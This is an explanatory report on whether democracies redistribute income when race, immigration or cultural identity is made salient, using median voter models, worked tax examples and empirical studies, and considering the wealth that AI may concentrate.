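# Voting against economic self-interest: can democracies redistribute when group identity is activated?

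## What it means to vote against one's economic interest

Redistribution is the use of taxes and public spending to move income or wealth from richer to poorer people. In a democracy, those who stand to gain from it are normally the majority. A few very high incomes pull the mean above the median (the income of the person in the middle), so more than half of the population earns less than the average. Median household income in the United States was $87,460 in 2025, according to *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (US Census Bureau, 2026). *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, Associated Press, 2026) reports $261,300 for the top tenth of households, a little over 13 times the figure for the poorest tenth.

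In a country where most people earn less than the average income, a modest flat tax paid out in equal shares would leave most people with more money. Yet many voters who would gain oppose taxes and benefits of this kind, and no rich democracy comes close to levelling incomes. One explanation is that politics is often about issues other than income, such as immigration or race, and that voters who think of themselves as members of a nation or an ethnic majority stop voting on the basis of their below-average incomes. Artificial intelligence makes the question more pressing because it may send a growing share of national income to a small number of owners. If group divisions stop a majority from taxing wealth today, they may also stop it from sharing the wealth that AI produces.

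### The median voter model

Economists who study how much a majority will redistribute usually start from Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). They argue that voters limit redistribution because they know high taxes discourage work and shrink the income there is to share. If voters considered only how income is divided, nothing would stop the majority from equalising incomes completely.

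A simplified version of their model fits in a few lines. The government takes a fraction t of every income and pays everyone the same grant. If taxation did no harm, the grant would equal tY, where Y is mean income. Suppose instead that the harm grows with the square of the tax rate and eats up t²/2 of mean income, which leaves a grant of (t − t²/2)Y. A voter with income y then ends up with

(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)Y.

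A small rise in the tax rate costs her in proportion to her own income, y, and brings in extra grant in proportion to (1 − t)Y. She wants the rate to go up until the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when y = (1 − t)Y. Her preferred rate is therefore

t = 1 − y/Y.

Anyone with income at or above the mean wants no redistribution. Someone with no income wants a tax rate of 100%, but only because this version of the model is simplified. In Meltzer and Richard's full model, people choose how much to work, so the rate that yields the largest grant is below 100%.

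In the median voter model, majority rule sets the tax rate preferred by the voter in the middle of the income distribution. Suppose that median income is 45,000 and mean income is 60,000. The median voter then prefers a rate of 1 − 45,000/60,000, or 25%. In a vote between 25% and 20%, she forms a majority with everyone poorer than she is, since they all want a rate of at least 25%. In a vote between 25% and 30%, she forms a majority with everyone richer. No other rate can beat 25%.

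Now suppose AI doubles the mean to 120,000 and the whole gain goes to people at the top, so the median stays at 45,000. The same voter now prefers 1 − 45,000/120,000, or 62.5%.

| Median voter, income 45,000 | Mean income 60,000 | Mean income 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate she prefers | 25% | 62.5% |
| Tax she pays at that rate | 11,250 | 28,125 |
| Grant she receives at that rate | 13,125 | 51,563 |
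| Her final income at that rate | 46,875 | 68,438 |
| Her final income at a rate of 10% | 46,200 | 51,900 |

The model therefore implies that voters will tax concentrated AI wealth more heavily than they tax the rich today, unless group identity prevents it. As the bottom row of the table shows, when the mean is 60,000, a median voter who gets a tax rate of 10% instead of 25% loses only 675 a year, which many people might accept for a party they like on other grounds. When the mean is 120,000, the same 10% rate costs her about 16,500 a year. An attachment strong enough to keep taxes low in the first case may not be strong enough in the second.

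Meltzer and Richard's full model is more complex but predicts a change in the same direction. Their tax rate depends on the ratio of mean income to the decisive voter's income, and on how strongly average income responds to taxes and grants. If that response stays constant, the tax rate rises with the ratio. They used this result to explain why governments grew in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, as countries dropped property and income requirements for voting and the decisive voter moved down the income distribution. They also assumed that voters know how taxes and transfers work, that voters care only about their own consumption and leisure, and that the election is about a single issue. Group identity could affect redistribution by making either of the last two assumptions false.

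### How well the model fits

The model has fit past income data poorly. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, called the evidence for it generally weak. The model implies that countries with more unequal incomes should have larger governments, but the United States and other English-speaking countries have more unequal incomes than Scandinavia and smaller governments. The earlier studies they cite mostly found no link between inequality and the size of government, or a negative one. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser attribute part of the gap between the United States and Europe to racial division. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested the model on the American states from 1979 to 1991 and got results that contrast with Meltzer and Richard's own.

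Luo and colleagues attributed the failure to the absence of capital in Meltzer and Richard's model, where everyone lives on wages or on the grant. They added people who also receive income from capital, and assumed that the state cannot tax that income. When capital income at the top rises, its recipients work less, and average taxable income falls towards the median voter's income. The median voter then has less to gain from taxation and chooses a lower rate, so in this model more inequality leads to smaller government.

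In data on fifteen rich countries from 1960 to 2007, Luo and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in capital-income inequality was associated with a fall in government spending of about 2.6% of GDP. After they controlled for this inequality, higher labour-income inequality was associated with larger government, as Meltzer and Richard expected. The measure of capital-income inequality is rough because it is the top 1%'s share of all income, which includes large salaries. Governments also do tax capital in practice, though often lightly. In *Inequality and the Size of US State Government*, Luo and Zhang used household survey data on capital income and again found that higher capital-income inequality was associated with smaller state governments. It had a significant effect in poorer states, while labour-income inequality mattered most in wealthier ones.

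The worked example above assumes that the extra 60,000 per head can be taxed. If the gain from AI is instead capital income that the government cannot tax, the taxable mean stays at 60,000, and a purely selfish median voter still wants a tax rate of 25%. A low tax on AI wealth would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that immigration or race had distracted voters.

### Why AI may concentrate income

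AI wealth covers profits, share values and other income from AI, including income that once went to workers. Economists expect it to be concentrated because machines may take over tasks people are now paid to do, and ownership of machines is far more unequal than people's capacity to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) illustrates the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, it cites 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

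How far labour's share of income falls depends on whether production still needs people. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, production requires physical capital and cognitive work, and either humans or AI can supply the cognitive work. If some essential tasks still require a person, those tasks become the bottleneck, the people who do them earn high pay, and labour's share eventually recovers. If AI can perform every essential task, the bottleneck moves to physical capital such as chips and robots, and its owners' share of income tends towards 100%. This last case is a theoretical limit. Growiec and colleagues also cite Minniti and co-authors, who found that AI development has lowered labour's share across European regions.

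A falling share for labour as a whole still leaves open what happens to the voter in the middle. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relation to the technology. In their model, as AI improves,

- people whose tasks AI can do, such as translators and customer-service staff, see their wages fall in absolute terms;
- people whom the AI industry needs, such as machine-learning engineers, see their wages grow faster than the economy;
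- people who do neither, such as nurses and teachers, see their wages keep pace with the economy.

In the median voter model, a nurse whose pay rises in step with mean income has the same ratio y/Y as before, and so prefers the same tax rate. A translator whose pay falls prefers a higher rate. The 62.5% figure applies when the median voter gets none of the growth.

Growth does not guarantee healthier public finances either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% and also raises wages, but a larger share of income goes to capital. At unchanged tax rates, budget deficits widen by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services grow with demand, but shrink by 1.5 points if governments hold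 services fixed in real terms. European voters who want services to keep up with their incomes would have to accept higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, even in a growing economy.

The proposals for sharing AI wealth differ mainly in what the state taxes or owns. A universal basic income, a form of universal dividend, pays every eligible person the same amount regardless of income or work, and its effect on inequality depends heavily on who pays for it. Universal basic capital gives each person a right to part of the income from capital, for instance through AI company shares that they cannot sell. Other proposals would tax capital in general, or robots, computing power or the use of AI models. Growiec and colleagues judge that universal basic capital, or a basic income financed from taxes on capital, has the best chance of permanently reducing inequality if AI can replace all labour. They argue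 that a tax on the use of AI models would become less important because, in the long run, the income goes to the owners of the hardware. They also warn that owners can move capital abroad unless governments act together.

Jackson and Kanik would tax the workers who gain most and compensate those whom AI displaces. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the necessary tax rate first rises and later falls, because a smaller share of a larger income is then enough. For all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Some people who build AI accept that taxes will follow. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expected "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

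### Interests and groups

Material self-interest is the effect of a policy on a voter's own household income, benefits and economic security. This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes what voters think is fair and what they want for their country, so a vote against material self-interest need not be a mistake. Few people would call a surgeon confused for voting to raise taxes on surgeons, for example. A voter's interest in redistribution also depends on which tax pays for it. Meltzer and Richard mention the pensioner with a large income from property, who gains when the state funds redistribution by taxing wages and loses when it taxes property.

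An out-group is the people a voter sees as outside the group he or she identifies with. The boundary can shift. An English electrician may see a Polish colleague as a foreigner during an argument about migration and as a fellow worker during a strike. Identity activation means making a group division prominent in voters' minds. A campaign, an event, or a survey that asks about immigrants just before it asks about taxes can do this.

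Welfare chauvinism combines support for generous benefits with a wish to keep them from outsiders. A welfare chauvinist may favour a very high tax rate, so the position differs from opposition to redistribution. It can also benefit those who remain eligible. If the state in the example above excludes a tenth of the population from the grant but continues to tax them, the grant for everyone else rises from 13,125 to about 14,580 at the same tax rate. A voter who rejects a benefit open to all residents may still be serving her household's economic interest if she can get the restricted version instead, but she loses money if the only alternative is no benefit.

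### Opinions, votes and policies

Complaints that people vote against their interests run together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One version of the claim is that voters hold opinions on taxes and benefits that would leave them worse off if enacted. For example, a voter with an income of 45,000 might tell an interviewer that she wants a 10% tax, although a 25% tax would suit her household better. Researchers can test this with surveys that record both income and attitudes, and they can use experiments to test whether reminding people of an out-group changes their answers. Polls on whether to share AI wealth also measure only opinions.

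Another claim is about how people vote. The same voter may want a tax rate of 25% and still choose a party that offers 10% because she agrees with it about immigration. Her opinion on tax is what the median voter model predicts. But Meltzer and Richard's result covers elections on a single issue, and in a general election she must accept or reject a party's whole programme. A referendum on one tax is closer to the model, so referendum results help separate dislike of redistribution from dislike of the party that proposes it.

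The remaining claim, about policy, is that the state redistributes less because of these opinions or votes. This is not necessarily true. If some poorer voters want low taxes and an equal number of richer voters want high ones, many people hold views against their material self-interest, yet the median preferred tax rate stays at 25%. A majority may also want 25%, vote for it, and get 10% because owners have moved their capital abroad or because legislators answer to donors. An experiment in which mentioning immigrants lowers support for a benefit by five points therefore measures only a change in opinion. That change would lower taxes only if it lasted until election day, mattered more to voters than the other issues on the ballot, and shifted enough voters near the middle to alter what a government can pass.

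## The case that people resist paying for benefits shared with out-groups

In the median voter model, a voter considers only what a tax will do to her own income. Alesina and Glaeser argued in *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004) that voters also care who gets the money. On this view, taxpayers will support poor people they regard as their own but resent supporting people who seem very different. The majority group therefore builds a generous welfare state if most of the poor belong to it, but votes for a smaller one if many of the poor belong to a racial minority, and its own poorer members then go without benefits too.

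The United States fits the second description. Much of the book's argument first appeared in a paper by Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2001), *Why Doesn't the United States Have a European-Style Welfare State?* They reported that in 1999 non-Hispanic whites made up 70.7% of the American population but only 46.1% of the poor. Benefits for people with low incomes therefore go disproportionately to minorities. The anti-solidarity effect is the loss of support for redistribution that occurs because some of the money would go to an out-group.

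Alesina and Glaeser argue that diversity only creates an opening, which politicians who oppose redistribution then exploit. They do not think people are born disliking other races. One of their examples is George Wallace, later a famous segregationist, who first ran for governor of Alabama in 1958 on a mainly anti-rich programme and lost to a more racist candidate endorsed by the Ku Klux Klan. In a review that shares the title of their book, *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe*, Saunders (2005) finds this part of the argument confused, because the book also describes Barry Goldwater and Richard Nixon as winning over southern whites without appealing to race.

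### Adding group loyalty to the median voter model

Take the voter from the earlier example, who earns 45,000 in a country where the mean income is 60,000. Suppose that she now cares about the final income of a typical poor person as well as her own. She gives that person's income a weight of w if the person belongs to her in-group and a lower weight, v, if the person belongs to the out-group. When the out-group makes up a share s of the poor, the average weight is

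A = (1 − s)w + sv.

A small rise in the tax rate costs her y and costs the poor person p, the poor person's income before tax, so she counts the total cost as y + Ap. Both of them receive the larger grant, so she counts the gain as (1 + A)(1 − t)Y. Setting the two equal gives her preferred rate:

t = 1 − [(y + Ap)/(1 + A)]/Y.

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of her income and the poor person's, and she votes as if she earned that amount. Suppose p is 15,000 and w is 0.5. If all the poor belong to her group, she votes like a selfish person who earns 35,000 and wants a tax of 41.7%. If half of them belong to an out-group she gives no weight, she votes like a selfish person who earns 39,000 and wants a tax of 35%.

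| Out-group's share of the poor | Preferred tax if she is indifferent to the out-group (v = 0) | Preferred tax if she is hostile to it (v = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 25% | 38.6% | 36.9% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| 75% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

A voter who is indifferent to the out-group never wants a rate below 25%, which she would choose if she were purely selfish, so indifference can cancel out her generosity but can't make her vote against her own income. She would do that only if she put a negative weight on the out-group, meaning that she would give up income to keep money from it, and if, in this example, the out-group made up more than two-thirds of the poor. A diverse country could therefore redistribute much less than a homogeneous one without anybody voting against material self-interest.

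She can also want a tax below 25% without any hostility to the out-group, if she cares about her whole group and not just its poor. Suppose the majority is three-quarters of the population and earns 72,000 on average, while the minority earns 24,000. A majority voter on 45,000 who gives her group's average income half as much weight as her own votes as if she earned 54,000, and wants a tax of only 10%. Lind (2007), in *Fractionalization and the size of government*, developed a fuller model of voters who care more about their own group, in which inequality between groups reduces support for redistribution and inequality within groups increases it.

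### The estimate that race explains half of the gap with Europe

In 1999, subsidies and transfers to households came to 11% of GDP in the United States and almost 20% in the European Union, according to Alesina and colleagues. Alesina and Glaeser's best-known claim is that racial division explains about half of the difference in social spending. They measured division with an index of fractionalisation, the probability that two randomly chosen people in a country belong to different groups. The index is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 0.5 if the population is split evenly between two groups.

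They estimated, across several dozen countries, how much social spending falls as the index rises, holding average income constant. They then multiplied that slope by the difference in the index between the United States and Western Europe to get the share of the spending gap associated with race. Pontusson (2006), in *The American Welfare State in Comparative Perspective*, reports the result as 40–60%. In the 2001 paper, which used a sample of 55 countries and more controls, a rise of 0.1 in racial fractionalisation was associated with social spending lower by about 0.75 percentage points of GDP. An index based on language had no significant effect.

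Alesina and Glaeser made a similar calculation for electoral systems and attributed the other half of the gap to political institutions, above all Europe's use of proportional representation. The two estimates rest on different sets of countries, so they do not add up to a complete explanation. Pontusson points out that the result for race depends on including some thirty developing countries, while the result for proportional representation holds only if those countries are left out. Racial fractionalisation is also low throughout Europe, so race cannot explain why social spending varies widely among European countries.

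Belgium is deeply divided by language but has one of Europe's largest welfare states. Alesina and Glaeser argue that this is because the Flemish majority was historically poorer than the French-speaking minority, so redistribution did not mean paying for a poor out-group. That fits the model above, in which the tax rate depends on who the poor are. It also means, as Pontusson notes, that a fractionalisation index measures the wrong thing, since a country with a rich minority can have the same score as a country with a poor one.

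Other countries also fit the argument badly. In the discussion published with the 2001 paper, the economist Robert Hall pointed out that Japan is extremely homogeneous but redistributes less than Europe. Saunders observed that Britain, Canada and Australia look more like the United States than like continental Europe in several of the book's graphs, and suggested that English-speaking countries share an old individualist culture. Canada fits his suggestion less well, since its total government spending was close to the European average. With so few rich democracies to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of race statistically from the effects of culture, electoral rules and history. I would treat the figure of one half as a rough upper estimate.

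Reviews of the wider literature also give reason for caution. Stichnoth and Van der Straeten (2009), in *Ethnic Diversity and Attitudes Towards Redistribution*, concluded that most studies find a small negative link between diversity and support for redistribution, and that the larger effects in some American studies do not hold in Canada or Europe. Elsner and Concannon (2020), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, found almost no correlation between immigration and redistribution across countries, though studies within countries more often find that diversity lowers support. But Schäuble, Mehl and Althammer (2026), in *Forced migration and the welfare state*, found no fall in support in European regions that took in many refugees.

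### Race and welfare inside the United States

American states share a constitution and a national culture, so comparing them removes some of these problems. In 1990 each state set its own payments under Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. Alesina and colleagues compared the maximum monthly payment to a family of three with the state's median income and the Black share of its population. Each additional percentage point of Black residents was associated with a $6.92 lower payment. A state where 30% of residents were Black would thus pay about $173 less a month than a state with the same median income where 5% were.

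White voters' reluctance to pay for Black recipients is one possible reason for low benefits in southern states. Frank Levy, an economist who commented on the paper, stressed another, which was employers' demand for cheap labour. In 1953 the median man in the South earned about $13,000, against $20,000 in the rest of the country (in 1999 dollars), and a decent national benefit would have given southern workers an alternative to badly paid jobs. Southern politicians kept a minimum benefit out of the Social Security Act of 1935, when their states barred most Black people from voting. Low benefits in those states may therefore owe as much to employers as to the wishes of the median white voter.

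Survey answers come closer to what voters want. Luttmer (2001), in *Group Loyalty and the Taste for Redistribution*, used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare. He found that support for welfare was lower where a larger share of the respondent's community received it, which he called a negative exposure effect. But support was higher where a larger share of local recipients belonged to the respondent's own racial group, which he called racial group loyalty. To check that the answers reflected real political choices, Luttmer compared them with votes on cuts in welfare benefits.

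Self-interest does not explain the loyalty effect, because the race of a neighbour on welfare does not affect a taxpayer's bill. A more serious problem is that people choose where to live. White residents who dislike paying for Black recipients may move away from them, leaving behind residents who are unusually tolerant. Luttmer's comparison would then understate the effect. Other differences between neighbourhoods could bias the estimate in either direction.

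### Students who paid to help their own faculty

*Social identity and preferences over redistribution* (Klor and Shayo, 2010) removed the problem of choice by assigning incomes at random. Klor and Shayo recruited 180 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for ten sessions of 18. In seven of the sessions, nine students came from the social sciences and nine from the humanities, and everyone knew which group they were in. In each of 40 rounds, a computer gave every student an income between 10 and 150 francs, a laboratory currency. The students learned their own income, each group's average and the overall average. They then voted in secret for a tax of either 20% or 40%, with the revenue shared equally among all 18.

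Taxes did no economic harm in this game, so a selfish student below the overall average should always have voted for the 40% tax, and a selfish student above it for the 20% tax. The informative votes came from students whose own interest conflicted with their group's, such as a poor student in the richer group. Poor students were 19 to 27 percentage points less likely to vote for the high tax when their group was the richer one. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this difference, because the low tax left incomes less equal.

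Klor and Shayo then classified each of the students by their pattern of votes:

| Type of voter | Told about the groups (126 students) | Not told about the groups (54 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised own income | 55.6% | 79.6% |
| Favoured own group | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Favoured equality | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| No clear type | 4.8% | 7.4% |

A third of the students therefore gave up money, though very little, for a group with ties as weak as those of a university faculty. The overall average was 66.7 francs, so a student on 20 francs lost about nine francs, or roughly five US cents, if the low tax won. No conflict between a student's own interest and the group's cost more than that. Even with so little at stake, students who favoured their group were less likely to vote for it as the relative cost rose. The probability fell by 8 percentage points each time the ratio of personal cost to the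 average group member's benefit rose by one. A poor voter who would lose thousands a year from a low tax on AI wealth has far more at stake than these students did.

The experiment also can't separate loyalty from rivalry. Total income was fixed and the groups were equally large, so whatever one faculty gained, the other lost.

### Does the objection concern the group or its willingness to work?

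In the Jerusalem experiment, a computer assigned incomes, so nobody could accuse the other faculty of laziness. In real politics, opponents of welfare very often say that recipients could work and choose not to. In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens linked white opposition to welfare to the belief that Black people are lazy.

Alesina and colleagues tested the link between views of Black people and support for welfare among 1,921 white respondents to the General Social Survey. They scored support as 1 for respondents who wanted more welfare spending, 0.5 for those who wanted the same amount and 0 for those who wanted less. Support was 0.03 lower for each step towards "lazy" on a seven-point scale about Black people. They call this effect weak and suspect that some people hid their views. But the difference between the two ends of the scale is 0.18, close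 to the 0.23 gap in support between Black respondents and everyone else.

The direction of causation is uncertain. The economist Steven Durlauf, another commentator on the paper, pointed out that some conservatives think all poor people are lazy and therefore think the same of any group with a high poverty rate. Their view of Black people would then follow from their view of the poor. Experiments that bring an out-group to mind before asking about taxes, including one run in six countries, are a better way to test which view comes first.

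European surveys show a similar ranking of who deserves help. Elsner and Concannon cite work by Wim van Oorschot in which respondents put immigrants below the elderly, the sick, the disabled and the unemployed. They use "anti-solidarity effect" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the view that immigrants deserve less because they chose to take the risk of moving. They also describe a model by Alesina and Stefanie Stantcheva in which voters want to help people who are poor through bad luck but not "freeloaders" who avoid work. In this model, a voter who thinks most immigrants are freeloaders wants less redistribution, and wants less still if she overestimates how many immigrants there are.

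Even when two motives produce the same vote, the motive matters because it determines what could change that vote. Suppose half of the poor belong to the out-group. If the voter on 45,000 gives in-group members a weight of 0.5 and the out-group none, she wants a tax of 35%. A second voter has no feelings about groups. She gives a weight of 0.5 to any poor person who is willing to work and none to those who are not, and she believes that 20% of the in-group poor and 80% of the out-group poor avoid work. Her average weights are therefore 0.4 for the in-group poor and 0.1 for the out-group poor, so she also wants a tax of 35%.

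Both women then learn that only 20% of the out-group poor avoid work. The second voter raises her preferred tax to 39.3%, but the first stays at 35% because idleness was never her objection.

The same difference affects which benefits can win support. A benefit that people receive only if they work meets the second voter's objection but not the first's. In 1999 the United States spent $32 billion on the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, and about $13.5 billion on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which had replaced the older cash benefit. Both go to people with low incomes, among whom minorities are over-represented, so the larger budget for working families suggests that many voters care about work. Luttmer's results also suggest this, since the effects he found were stronger where most recipients had no job or were unmarried mothers.

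The first voter might change her mind if her idea of who belongs to her group changed. White Americans whose family had recently brought a Black friend home for dinner scored 0.04 higher on support for welfare, but that may only mean that less prejudiced families have more Black friends. Alesina and colleagues also describe an experiment in which boys split into teams at random soon became hostile to the other team, which at least shows how quickly new group boundaries can form.

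Many real voters probably combine the two motives, and the belief about work may come from hostility to the group. That belief does not follow the facts closely. In the 1990s, men aged 25–54 in the poorest fifth of the population worked an average of 27 hours a week in the United States and 26 in Germany. Yet 70% of Americans blamed poverty on laziness, while 70% of western Germans blamed it on society. If beliefs about the poor depend so little on how much the poor work, publishing better employment figures may change fewer votes than the example of the second voter implies.

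## The case that cultural conflict displaces conflict over income

A voter can also turn against redistribution without thinking about who receives it. If an election is about immigration, abortion and policing, a cleaner with a below-average income may come to see herself mainly as a patriot or a Christian, and then want lower taxes than she did when she saw herself as working class. This shift from identifying with an economic class to identifying with a nation or cultural group is called identity switching.

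The policy-bundle effect is the loss of redistribution that occurs because voters choose a party for its stand on race or immigration and get its economic programme with it. This can happen without voters changing their minds about taxes, so a survey about taxes would miss it, although the survey could detect identity switching.

### Poor voters who identify with the nation

Gennaioli and Tabellini (2024), in *Identity Politics*, credit Moses Shayo, one of the two economists behind the Jerusalem experiment, with first applying social identity to the politics of redistribution. In *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy* (2009), Shayo assumed that a voter cares about her own income, the status of the group she identifies with, and how different she feels from its typical member:

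satisfaction = own income + g × status − d × distance².

The weights g and d measure how much status and distance matter to her. The status of the working class depends partly on how its incomes compare with those of the rich, and the status of a nation on how it compares with other nations. Distance covers differences in traits such as income, language and religion, and a trait counts for more when people are thinking about it. She identifies with whichever group gives her more satisfaction. For a poor person that is often the nation, because a successful country offers more status than its lowest class.

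The voter in the earlier example earns 45,000 where the mean is 60,000. Suppose the poorer half of the country averages 36,000, the richer half averages 84,000, and g is 0.25. With no group loyalty, she wants a tax of 25%. If she identifies with the poorer half, she wants 45%, because she also wants to narrow the gap with the richer half. If she identifies with the nation, she wants only 20%, because narrowing that gap does nothing for her group and taxes shrink the national average, which lowers the country's standing.

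A tax of 20% leaves her with 46,800, which is 75 less than at 25%. A tax of 45% leaves her with 45,675, or 1,200 less than at 25%. In this example, loyalty to her class costs her more than patriotism does, because the higher tax does more economic harm. Most of the fall from 45% to 20%, the part down to 25%, leaves her with more money.

In international survey data, Shayo found that poorer people were more likely to identify with the nation, and that people who did so wanted less redistribution. Democracies with stronger national identification also redistributed less. That last correlation could reflect causation in either direction, since a country that does little for the poor leaves its working class with low status, which in Shayo's model leads poor people to identify with the nation.

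### How a political conflict selects an identity

In *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict*, Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini (2021) assumed that identity changes what voters believe. They left status out of their model, partly because people often identify with underdogs. A voter in the model can identify with her economic class or with her cultural group, conservative or progressive. She identifies along whichever division produces the larger conflict over policy, measured by how much the average member of one group would lose if the other group got its way.

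Once a voter identifies with a group, she gives too much weight to the facts and opinions that distinguish it from the opposing group. If she identifies as lower class, she thinks of stories about people like her who lost their jobs, and becomes too pessimistic about her own income. If she identifies as conservative, she thinks of crimes by immigrants and waste in government. Her identity changes what comes to mind even though she has learned nothing new.

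A simplified version of the model changes one term in the median voter's formula:

t = v − y/Y.

Here v is the value she puts on each dollar of public spending. It was 1 in the original example, where the government handed out cash. Bonomi and colleagues argue that progressives value public spending more because they trust the government more and feel stronger obligations to strangers. Suppose v is 1.2 for conservatives and 1.4 for progressives. The lower class earns 45,000 on average and the upper class 75,000, and each class contains as many conservatives as progressives.

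The average lower-class voter then wants a tax of 55%, and the average upper-class voter wants 5%. Conservatives and progressives are closer together on taxes, at 20% and 40%, but they also disagree about immigration. While immigration matters little to voters, the class conflict is larger, so they identify by class. If many immigrants arrive and the issue becomes important enough, the cultural conflict outgrows the class conflict, and voters identify as conservatives or progressives instead.

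Suppose a conservative earns 45,000, and identifying with a group moves her beliefs by a fifth of the difference between that group and the opposing one. When she identifies with the lower class, she expects to earn 6,000 less than she will. When she identifies with conservatives, she values public spending at 1.16 instead of 1.2.

| | No group identity | Identifies with her class | Identifies with conservatives |
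|---|---|---|---|
| Income she expects | 45,000 | 39,000 | 45,000 |
| Value she puts on a dollar of public spending | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Tax she prefers | 45% | 55% | 41% |

Her preferred tax falls by 14 points after the switch, although her income has not changed. Ten points of the fall occur because she stops underestimating what she will earn, and four because she has become more conservative. The switch corrected her larger mistake, so it would be odd to say that culture has blinded her to her interests. Bonomi and colleagues likewise find that when voters identify by class and the lower class is the majority, taxes exceed the rate that maximises average welfare.

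A progressive on 75,000 moves in the opposite direction, from 5% to 19%. The effect on actual taxes therefore depends on how many voters of each kind there are. In the full model, taxes fall after a switch if the lower class and the conservatives are equally large majorities.

### Signs of a switch in American surveys

Bonomi and colleagues looked for a switch from economic to cultural conflict in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. After 2008, disagreement about immigration, race and abortion rose sharply, while disagreement about public spending stayed flat or fell. The correlation between cultural progressivism and support for redistribution also more than doubled between 2008 and 2016.

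They also used an algorithm to sort respondents into two clusters by their policy views. In the surveys from 2000 to 2008, income class predicted a respondent's cluster and religiosity did not. In the surveys from 2012 to 2016, religiosity was the main predictor.

Some of these trends could have other causes. The spread of higher education may have divided the country into a progressive elite and everyone else, without any change in how people identify. Bonomi and colleagues reply that this would also have increased disagreement about public spending, since people with stronger cultural views tend to have stronger views on government too. Voters may also have sorted themselves into the party they agreed with, or politicians may have persuaded their supporters to adopt the party line. But the trends were similar among independents, whom party leaders should influence less. These replies are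 reasonable, though Bonomi and colleagues concede that they observed neither identities nor beliefs and so could not rigorously test their mechanism.

Their evidence that cultural issues became more important to voters comes from a Pew survey in which far more Americans named race or immigration among the country's most important problems from 2012 onwards. The chart leaves out the economy and unemployment because these follow the business cycle. But Pew recorded at most three answers from each person, so as fears about jobs faded after the recession, other problems would have filled the freed places even if nobody cared about them more than before.

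Voters can also return to identifying with their class. Bonomi and colleagues cite the political scientist Eric Schickler on the 1930s and 1940s, when American industrial unions combined civil rights and workers' rights in a single cause. The unions acted partly out of conviction, but they also had a practical reason to recruit Black migrants from the South, whom employers could use to replace strikers. The Democratic Party, which had long supported racial discrimination, eventually followed the unions.

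### Parties that spread stereotypes

The 2021 model does not include propaganda. Gennaioli and Tabellini later added two parties that choose policies and pay to spread stereotypes. Each party has historical ties to certain groups, whose members trust its promises and listen to its messages.

Suppose a right-wing party says that immigrants are criminals. Conservatives become more hostile to immigration, but progressives become more progressive, because the conservatives they oppose now look more extreme. The party still gains votes overall because its own side listens more closely. The left-wing party faces the same incentive, so both parties spend money to make voters more extreme. When voters identify by culture, the parties spread cultural stereotypes and move further apart on immigration and closer together on taxes. Poor conservatives who used to vote for the left then have less reason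 to fear the right's economic policy.

Gennaioli and Tabellini assume that parties take voters' identities as given, so a politician in their model can inflame a cultural conflict voters already care about but can't start one to distract them from taxes. They leave that possibility to future research, a large omission for anyone who suspects that wealthy interests promote culture wars to keep their taxes low.

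In a survey in early 2022, 3,000 Americans each chose the one thing that defined them first and foremost. About 69% chose a cultural identity, such as religion, race or local community, 17% chose a political party, and only 15% chose an economic class. But class was only one of eight options, so people picking at random would have chosen it about 12% of the time. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence that class no longer matters to the other 85%.

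The answers did correlate with political views. People who identified as cultural conservatives and progressives disagreed about both culture and economics, whereas those who identified with the upper and lower classes disagreed only about economics. In the 2020 election, 45% of the cultural conservatives voted Republican and 36% Democratic, compared with 17% and 53% of the progressives.

### Opinions where Chinese imports rose

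An economic loss ought to make people want more redistribution. Gennaioli and Tabellini tested this using the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that damaged some American manufacturing areas far more than others. The economist David Autor and colleagues had already shown that the shock helped the Republican Party.

In the theory, a trade shock that hurts conservatives more than progressives divides the two groups over trade, which can lead voters to identify with their cultural group. Less educated workers tend to be more conservative and to face more competition from imports, so a trade shock is likely to hurt conservatives more. Conservatives in the damaged areas should then oppose immigration more strongly, and the poor there should want less redistribution.

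About 9,400 people answered the same questions in 2010 and 2014. Gennaioli and Tabellini compared how respondents' views changed in areas where Chinese imports had grown by different amounts since 2004. Strong local demand can also increase imports, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase caused by changes in China. They also controlled for features of each area, such as its dependence on manufacturing.

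Residents of the harder-hit areas became less favourable to both immigration and redistribution. Views of immigration hardened much more among religious people than secular people. Support for redistribution fell about twice as much in the poorest third of the sample as in the rest. Hardship alone can't easily explain this pattern, because an earlier version of the paper found no link between these changes of opinion and how severe the 2008 financial crisis was locally. The spread of industrial robots, which also hurt less educated workers most, did worsen attitudes to immigrants.

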